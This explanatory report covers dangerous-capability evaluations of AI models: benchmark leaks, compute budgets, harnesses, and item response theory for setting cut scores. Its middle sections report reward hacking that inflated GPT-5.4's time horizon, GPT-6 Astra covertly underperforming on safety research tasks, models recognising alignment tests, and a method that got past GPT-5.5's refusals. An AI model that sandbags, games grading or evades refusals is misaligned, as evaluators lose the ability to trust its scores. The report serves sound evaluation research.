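*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied models that search the web while answering medical questions. It distinguished three kinds of leak: the search turns up pages about the benchmark, a page containing the question, or a page containing both the question and the answer. The main model studied, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer online for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test built from Indian medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam-based test.

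The overall effect on scores was smaller, at most 4%, because the model would have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. That estimate is rough because it assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult. On one benchmark, Tongyi did worse on questions where its searches led to benchmark pages (88.0% against 92.8%), perhaps because it searched more on hard questions.

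Answers a model remembers can be difficult to tell apart from answers it finds by searching. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it. With no web access and no time to reason before answering, it scored 24.0%. Some of those responses contained long chains of deduction, so Anthropic also scored the short responses separately. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on the share of answers the model had memorised.

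### Which way the error runs

Suppose that a model's true score is s, that a share L of the questions has leaked, and that a leak turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability r. Then, on average:

observed score = s + L × r × (1 − s)

If a fifth of the questions have leaked (L = 0.2) and the model benefits from a leaked question half of the time (r = 0.5), L × r is 0.1. A model that scores 40% on this test has a true score of about 33%. If the cut score is 50%, the model is about 17 points below it, not 10, because the leak raised its score. A model with a true score of 46% would score about 51% and would not be cleared, which is a false alarm.

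A developer who overlooks a leak is therefore unlikely to clear a dangerous model because of it, provided the test was suitable to begin with and leaks can only help the model. There are exceptions. If the experts whose average sets the cut score had seen the questions, the cut score would be too high. Leaked items that link two different tests can distort the comparison in either direction, and a model that recognises a test may choose to do badly on it. Related material can also mislead a model. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models had to predict how changes to a virus would affect it. When Anthropic offered them public data on a different variety of the same virus to train on, they generally did worse.

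A memorised answer can still be a sign of real danger. A model that has memorised a laboratory method can pass it on to a novice just as well as one that worked it out. Such knowledge may be part of the threat if the threshold concerns known weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can invent new ones.

### Throwing out scores that the model earned

A developer that suspects a leak may discount a high score, and if the suspicion is wrong, it can wrongly clear the model. Anthropic's improved checks on Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11 BrowseComp answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. For a single-agent version of the test, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them.

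Marking suspicious answers wrong is cautious when a company is reporting how capable its model is, but lenient when it is trying to rule out a capability. Suppose a model answers 52 of 100 questions correctly, the threshold is 50%, and a filter flags 11 of the correct answers. Marking all 11 wrong lowers the score to 41%, just low enough to clear the model at 95% confidence. If the model would still answer 8 of the 11 correctly on a rerun, the fair score is 49%, which is too high to clear it. Deleting the flagged questions instead gives 41 out of 89, or 46%. This is also below the fair score, because the filter looks for suspicious successes and so removes questions the model got right.

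Finding test questions in the training data is not enough reason to dismiss a score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 of the questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. With only 100 questions, the comparison could have missed a small effect of memorization, but a developer who dismissed the CharXiv scores would have ignored mostly real ability. For another test, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic couldn't write enough equivalent questions and left out the results.

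For three versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory, then recalculated the scores without the flagged problems at every level of strictness. At its reference level, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Certifiers could also calculate scores at a range of strictness levels, and clear a model only if it stays below the capability threshold when every flagged answer counts as correct. If it doesn't, they can rerun the flagged questions with the leaks closed or write new versions of them.

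### Removing a topic from training

Developers sometimes remove dangerous subject matter from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering out biology texts that someone might misuse. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons, without losing ability elsewhere.

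The models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text, so they would have done well on the fine-tuning check that Clymer and colleagues recommended. But they could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An attack that combined further training with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried.

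The filtering helps because an attacker now has to find the documents. But the low score shows only that the model can't recall the material unaided. A developer who concludes that the model lacks the ability could clear one that is dangerous in the hands of anyone with a search engine or a folder of papers. To rule that out, evaluators need to repeat the test with documents a realistic attacker could supply.

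### What each remedy costs in outside checking

The simplest remedy for leaks during the test is to block known sources. Anthropic blocks websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and publishes the list. A Claude model then checks the records of each attempt for leaks that got through. A blocklist covers only the pages somebody has thought of, so Wang and colleagues also recommend isolating test environments and publishing search logs so that outsiders can look for leaks.

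*SWE Atlas* recommends switching off internet access in future runs. This prevents the leak but can remove a tool that a real attacker would have. Without web search, Tongyi's score on MedMCQA fell from 87.3% to 72.5%, far more than the 4% that Wang and colleagues report as the largest effect of leaks on any of their benchmarks. A finding that a model is below the threshold, if based on its offline score, would apply only to the model without web access.

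Outsiders can easily inspect dated items. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic's training cutoff for Mythos Preview, so the model's score of 97.6% can't come from having seen the exam in training. But the exam has only six problems, and it won't be new to models trained later. Anyone relying on the dates also has to trust the developer's account of when training ended. Each new set of items also needs its own cut score, which removes much of the convenience of a fixed benchmark.

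Private questions can stay useful for longer, though models may still improve until they answer nearly all of them correctly. The questions can also leak through use. To test companies' models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they held a few back in case the rest got out. For outsiders, the main drawback of secrecy is that they can't check the test for faults. OpenAI could audit the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but readers of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview saw only that the model did badly on the test of evading DNA suppliers' checks. Anthropic later said that this was mainly because the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach.

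Unpublished experimental data offers stronger protection, since neither the questions nor the answers have been public. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on such data with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one test, the model had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would still let the shell package its contents. The model had no internet access and could submit its predictions to Dyno's scoring system only once. In another test, it analysed and designed RNA sequences, a task Dyno had already given to 57 people. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of those people at prediction but didn't reach the 75th at design. Memory of these sequences can't explain the score above the 90th percentile, so Anthropic has no reason to discount it.

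Having Dyno hold the answers also makes it harder for Anthropic to train on them or adjust the grading. But outsiders have to trust both companies, and they can't check whether the 1,000 changes are a fair sample or whether the measurements are correct.

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklists | The model finds an unlisted page | The list, and the search logs if published |
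| Dated items | Training data includes older look-alikes | The questions, but rarely the training dates |
| Private questions | Questions leak when evaluators use them | Very little while the test is in use |
| Unpublished data held by another organisation | The data is faulty or unrepresentative | The method and scores, but not the answers |

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret but promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publication would let outsiders check old results, but the test would then have to be retired. This works well for school arithmetic, but the questions in a bioweapons test may be too dangerous to publish even after the test is retired. An independent body could inspect those questions under confidentiality, and everyone else would have to rely on its judgement.

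## Scores that understate what a model can do

A leaked answer makes a model look more capable than it is, but many other faults make it look less capable. A model may fail a task it could otherwise do because it runs out of computing budget, lacks a tool, refuses the request or a broken grader marks its answer wrong. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 40% of the tasks can do at least those, and perhaps others under different test conditions.

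A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are real. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR first put at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its grading. Evaluators can wrongly flag a model if they miss such a shortcut, or wrongly clear it if they fail to bring out an ability it has.

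### Too small a computing budget

A model working through a long task reads and writes tokens at every step, and evaluators usually stop it after a set number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of raising this limit. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on tasks from five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. They added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when the record of their work grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. On the five main benchmarks, each model tried each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without.

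AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

How much of a model's capability an evaluator misses depends on the budget they use. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget in common use. TerminalBench tests models on command-line tasks, and HealthBench tests them on medical conversations.

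| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Published evaluations on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, use between about half a million and 16 million tokens. Evaluating with the smallest budget misses the whole 25% gain, while the largest captures almost all of it. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

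A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. One of its simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

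Newer models gained most from larger token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models in AISI's analysis had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. A developer with a cut score of eight hours would certify such a model as below the threshold at the smaller budget but not at the larger one. The larger budget also made the past year's trend in task length about 60% steeper. These are averages, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

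To judge whether a still larger budget would help, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is rising at the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Score growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 point counts as weak. For example, a model might score 37% with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million on a 100-question test with a cut score of 50%. A developer who allowed only for sampling error could certify that the model is below the cut score. But its score grew at a rate of 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points, so if the trend continued it would reach 50% with 100 million tokens. On TerminalBench, the scores of all six models were still growing by more than 1 point at the token limit, as were those of all ten models on the short hacking tasks.

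When longer attempts stop raising a model's score, the model may still be able to score higher if the same budget is used differently. On HealthBench, longer attempts made almost no difference, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only 3 points on average, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who keeps the method that worked best for last year's models may therefore underestimate this year's.

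Feedback can affect a score as much as the number of tokens does. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. As with repeated attempts, the relevant figure depends on whether the attacker can check each result.

Extra computing doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but didn't meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive security investigations. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Much of hacking allows this kind of checking, and an attacker could afford the extra computing. In an earlier study, AISI put the average cost of a run at under $1 for easier challenges and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. An attacker may need only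 one success, while an evaluator has to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks.

### Weak tools and software

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one.

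Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40. The new scaffold took the model from just under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40. Anthropic compared best results rather than averages, so luck may explain part of the difference. The scaffold did not change the verdict on this test, because both results exceeded the 100-fold cut score, but it would have if the cut score had been 300-fold. Anthropic concluded that the available tools were preventing the model from using some of its ability.

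A model just below a cut score needs much less help to cross it than one far below it. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 over ten runs, just under the cut score of 22.5. A scaffold that let it solve two more problems per run would have raised its average above the cut score.

An even larger gap appeared when the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The difference is nearly four times the usual margin of sampling error on a 100-question test. The score from the foundation's harness still beat every other publicly released model (Fortune, 2026), but it greatly understated what Astra could do.

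### Refusals, grading errors and low effort

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and tests of dangerous abilities often consist of such requests. A model that could solve 55% of the tasks but refuses one in five, regardless of difficulty, will score 44%. Leaving out the refused tasks isn't a safe correction, because the model may have refused the most dangerous ones. Testing a version without the refusal training is better, as Anthropic does with some snapshots. In its hacking tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also monitored refusals and found they had not lowered performance.

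Refusals can still protect the public, but they are a safeguard and don't show that the model lacks the capability, so a developer who relies on them has to test them. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

Grading errors can lower a model's score, much as faulty test items do. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its AI research tests and found grading failures and problems with the format of submissions. Because it had run each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score, it judged that the errors did not affect the overall picture. But reporting the highest score doesn't help if the grader is wrong every time.

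In the same comparison, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing a working solution and introduced a bug before submitting it. Grading only the final version gives no credit for the working one, which a person using the model could have saved. McFadyen and colleagues similarly saw models on HealthBench reach a good answer and then make it worse.

A score can also understate a model's ability because the model did too little work. Opus 4.6 has four effort settings, and a test at the default setting may miss what the model can do at the highest. Evaluators can check how failed attempts end to learn what might raise the score. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models feedback on TerminalBench, 39% of failed attempts ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended with the model repeating similar answers. Many of the TerminalBench attempts might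 succeed with a larger token budget, but on SWE-Bench Pro the evaluator would probably need to try a different harness or a fresh start.

### Underperformance and test recognition

A model's effort can also depend on a task's subject. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling its users. OpenAI presented otherwise matched coding tasks as either AI safety research or AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, according to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

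*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Leaving out Astra's open refusals reduced its gap only from 6 points to 5, so an evaluator who only counted refusals would have missed most of the problem. The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI left out every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

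OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically underperforming. It considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that the model's written reasoning did not reveal. The experiment covered research tasks, not tests for dangerous abilities, but if caution was the cause, tests about weapons or hacking could easily provoke it too.

Models can also suspect that they are being tested, and reviewers look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. These checks may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from its pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

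A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of abilities. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, although 52% of the samples showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, which examines how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. This result is reassuring about one model in one setting, but evaluators can't use it to determine whether another low score reflects inability or unwillingness. Clinicians face the same question when they test a patient for impairment.

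### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI advises evaluators to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing models. To find out what a model can do, it advises them to use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. An evaluation meant to rule out a capability needs the strongest setup, because a standard harness may leave out something the model needs. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness summarised earlier work as the task grew longer.

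OpenAI says evaluators should not call a score the model's ceiling if it is still rising with the budget. If it is still rising at the largest feasible budget, they should state clearly that the result is only a lower-bound estimate. OpenAI cites one of AISI's simulated networks, where increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

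When a user can make repeated attempts, OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If attempts are independent, this is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $5 per attempt would be far below a cut score of 50%, yet each success would cost only $250 on average.

The guidance also recommends reporting the number of attempts, the tokens, time and money used, and the tools, safeguards and checks for faults. OpenAI wants anyone testing its models to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent, because real users are likely to have it. That is a sensible minimum, but an attacker may have better tools.

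### Can a test set an upper bound?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no evaluation, however thorough, can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model. A model that fails a test may later succeed with further training, better software or a new way of using it. It may also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt.

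The main example is a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of one type of flaw. With new software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several, an increase that no reasonable safety margin would have covered.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence of inability. Its strength as evidence depends on how often elicitation fails. On the well-matched test from the first section, a failure left a 1.4% chance that the model was capable. Suppose the evaluators' setup fails to elicit the ability in a quarter of capable models, which then fail 90% of the time, as incapable ones do. Capable models would then fail about 26% of the time overall, and the chance that a model that failed is capable would rise to about 7%, five times as high but still well below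 the 20% the evaluator started with. Nobody knows whether the right share is a quarter or three-quarters. Developers could roughly estimate it by retesting old models with current software and counting how many cross a cut score that they originally missed.

A developer cannot establish an upper bound on everything a model could ever do, but a certificate might only need to cover what certain people could get it to do. For example, it could state that a team with publicly available agent software and $1,000 of computing per target will not get the model above 50% on a specified kind of task within six months. To support this, evaluators would spend well over $1,000 per target, try several harnesses, train the model further on similar tasks, and check that its score levels off far enough below 50% to allow for better tools.

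Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reasoning. They write that evaluators assessing human misuse need to consider only what people can elicit, and could in principle assess the risk if they were better at elicitation than the attackers. Evaluators may have advantages such as access to versions without safety training, but only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. They also thought evaluations in 2024 were very likely to miss important abilities or routes to harm.

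A claim that a model is below a capability threshold must base its testing budget on an analysis of the attacker. In *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, mtslive quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asking what budget developers should use for safety tests if a model's ability depends on how much computing power it uses. A developer who can choose any budget could make a model look harmless by picking a small one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks on this point because it listed elicitation methods without linking them to what attackers might do.

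Readers also need to know how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about a test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose their elicitation methods, so that others can see what they did not try.

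The time limit matters because tools improve even when the model stays the same. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five, and all of them had been using a different or easier standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It did not report similar follow-up with the other eleven. If it questioned only the five, their revised answers could only make the model more likely to be cleared.

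A claim that a model is below a capability threshold can expire after six months if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary. Such a claim is a poor basis for publishing the weights, because the developer cannot recall them when it expires.

Even a carefully worded claim about what people can elicit from a model does not limit what the model can do, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. Such a claim also assumes that the model was trying during the tests. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that behavioural tests alone give no upper bound on capability unless the AI model cooperates. More elicitation does not remove that assumption, and a score that has levelled off looks the same whether the model is unable or unwilling to go further.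 Further training may bring out a skill that people can demonstrate, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, but nobody can write training examples for a skill that no person has.

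## Item response theory and where a test is precise

Even when evaluators bring out a model's best performance on every question, its score depends on how hard the questions were. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and it measures temperature only because we know how mercury expands with heat. Item response theory tries to link test answers to ability in the same way. Psychologists developed it for people, and AI researchers now use it for models. For certification, its most useful result is that a test can be precise at one level of ability and nearly useless at another.

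### From one question to a scale

*A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) opens with a question about the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm. The options are 9.00, 18.85 and 28.27 square centimetres. The last is correct, and 18.85 comes from confusing the area with the circumference. People who know more geometry are more likely to get this right, and item response theory assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with ability.

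The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, often called the Rasch model:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test taker's latent ability (its unobserved skill), and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

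The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a, which controls how steeply the chance rises:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a discrimination of 1.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 82% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 18% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so an answer is much weaker evidence of which model is stronger. METR's time-horizon curve has this form, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the model's horizon as the ability. Epoch AI's capabilities index fits a similar curve to whole benchmarks.

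A three-parameter model allows for guessing by setting a lower limit, c, on the chance of success, so that P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b)). For a question with four options, c is usually about 0.25.

In the one-parameter model, the ability estimate depends only on how many items a test taker gets right, while in the two-parameter model it also depends on which ones. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, gives the example of a test with two items, one with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the other with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2. Someone who gets only the first item right has an estimated ability of about 1.05, while someone with the same raw score who gets only the second right has an estimated ability of about 2.1. A cut score in percentage points can therefore correspond to a range of abilities.

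### Information and the standard error

How much an answer reveals about ability depends on how quickly the chance of success changes with ability, compared with the random variation in the answer. In the two-parameter model, the chance of success changes at a rate of aP(1 − P) per unit of ability. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

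item information = [aP(1 − P)]² ÷ P(1 − P) = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative about models whose ability equals its difficulty. Discrimination enters as a square, so an item with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information at that point. The test information is the sum over all the items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is:

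standard error = 1 ÷ √(test information)

Suppose a benchmark has 50 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.

| Model's ability | Expected correct answers | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 16.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

The standard error is nearly five times as large at ability 3 as at ability 0. To measure a model at 3 as precisely as these 50 items measure a model at 0, a developer would need about 1,150 items of the same kind, or 50 items with a difficulty of 3.

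The error in the percentage score instead falls, from about 7 points for the model at 0 to only 1.5 points for the model at 3, because the score of a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. A developer can therefore report a narrow interval around a score near the ceiling while knowing very little about the model's ability.

Guessing makes items less informative, especially about weak models. If a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, as on a four-option item, the item loses 40% of its information about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. It loses almost seven-eighths of its information about a model whose ability is two units lower, because most of that model's correct answers are lucky guesses.

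### Placing items near the cut

Suppose the capability threshold is an ability of 2, and a model's estimated ability is 1.5. On the 50-item benchmark above, the standard error at 1.5 is 0.32, so the 95% upper bound is 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.32, or about 2.03, and the developer can't certify that the model is below the threshold. If the 50 items had the same discrimination but a difficulty of 2, matching the threshold, the standard error would be 0.20 and the upper bound 1.83, which is low enough to certify the model.

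A developer could also use easier or harder items, which would change what a failure implies. The table compares a model at the cut with a model two units below it, again with a discrimination of 1.5. A lower likelihood ratio between the two is stronger evidence that a model is well below the cut.

| Item difficulty | Model at the cut fails | Model two units below fails | Likelihood ratio for a failure |
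|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below the cut | 4.7% | 50.0% | 0.09 |
| At the cut | 50.0% | 95.3% | 0.52 |
| Three units above the cut | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.99 |

A single failure on the easy item is stronger evidence that a model is below the threshold than 200 failures on the hard one. Clymer and colleagues advise testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task, and this is the statistical reason to do so. But a model just below the threshold would also pass most of the easy items, so a developer needs items with difficulty near the threshold to settle close cases.

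Failing an easy item is also weaker evidence of low ability when the failure could be a grading error. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers at random, the likelihood ratio for that failure rises from 0.09 to 0.26.

### Perfect and zero scores

One standard way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Evaluators find the peak by looking for the point where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Briggs gives the slope for the two-parameter model:

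slope = Σ a(u − P), summing over the items

Here u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer is correct, every term is a(1 − P), which is positive at any ability, so the likelihood keeps rising with ability and the estimate is infinite. If every answer is wrong, every term is negative and the estimate is minus infinity. In Briggs's data from 1,500 students who took a 31-question state mathematics test, two students with perfect scores and one with zero had no finite estimate.

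A model that scores zero still has a finite upper bound on its ability. If it gets 0 of 50 items correct, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. At a discrimination of 1.5, this puts its ability at least 1.9 units below the difficulty of the items. If the threshold is 2 and the items are at 3, the upper bound on ability is 1.1, so the developer can clear the model. If the items are at 5, the bound is 3.1, and the developer can't clear the model despite its score of zero.

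Evaluators often avoid infinite estimates by adding a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the answers about how abilities are distributed. The prior is commonly a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It pulls every estimate towards the average, which is convenient for ranking students but dangerous for certifying a strong model. On the 50-item benchmark with difficulty 0, a model with 49 correct answers has a maximum-likelihood ability of about 2.6, but its most probable ability under this prior is about 2.0. Even a perfect score gives only 2.3, so a developer who compared this estimate with a cut of 2.5 would certify every model as below the threshold, whatever its true ability.

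### Calibrating the items

In practice, researchers estimate the items' difficulties and discriminations through calibration. They give the items to many test takers, record every right and wrong answer, and find the abilities and item parameters that best fit all the answers. They then hold the item parameters fixed to estimate the ability of new test takers. Because all the items are on one scale, two models can answer different items and still get comparable ability estimates.

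The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose the origin and the unit, often by giving the calibration models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average of those models, which doesn't establish whether a model with that ability could help someone make a weapon. A developer still has to locate the capability threshold on the scale, perhaps by having people with the relevant skill take the same test.

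Calibration is also weakest at the difficulty levels that matter most for certification. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that items no calibration model solved all end up with effectively the same maximum difficulty, because the data can't distinguish items just beyond the best of those models from items far beyond it. These items are the ones needed to measure a new model that is stronger than any in the calibration group, as the newest models often are.

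### Choosing items during the test

Once items are calibrated, evaluators can choose them to suit each model. An adaptive test begins with one item, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. This repeats until the test reaches a set length or the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a set level.

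Hofmann and colleagues built a system of this kind, Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated two-parameter item response models for six benchmarks on the published results of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during training, for a total of 2,802 combinations of benchmark and training snapshot. To check validity, they used a language model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table shows the average error in predicted rank, so lower is better.

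| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Replacing percentages with ability estimates produced most of the improvement in validity, while adaptive selection mattered more for stability. Adaptive selection cut the jumps between successive snapshots by more than half at every test length. Without it, ability estimates from 500 random items varied slightly more between snapshots than plain percentages did. The adaptive test also avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive session on MMLU contained an average of 0.01 known mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in a random one.

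Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The number of items needed ranged from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway through. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) report similar savings in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. After calibrating on existing results, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark from a pool of 37,682.

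These are tests of ranking and tracking models, but a certifier only needs to know whether a model is below the cut. If the cut is at 2, it doesn't matter whether the model's ability is −1 or −2. The test should favour items that are informative at the cut and stop when the interval around the model's ability no longer includes the cut, as some adaptive licensing exams do. Saving questions is also less important for a certifier, because running a model on another hundred multiple-choice questions costs little and a dangerous-capability test may have few items to choose from.

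### Writing new items at a model's limit

An adaptive test can't help if its pool has no items hard enough for the model. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which generates new items. They first tested nine reference models on four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with several constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Each model tried each item 40 times. They kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and placed them on a Rasch scale.

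When a new model falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program looks for items the model passes about half the time by combining simple requests with features that make them harder. The reference models then attempt the new items, which puts those items on the original scale.

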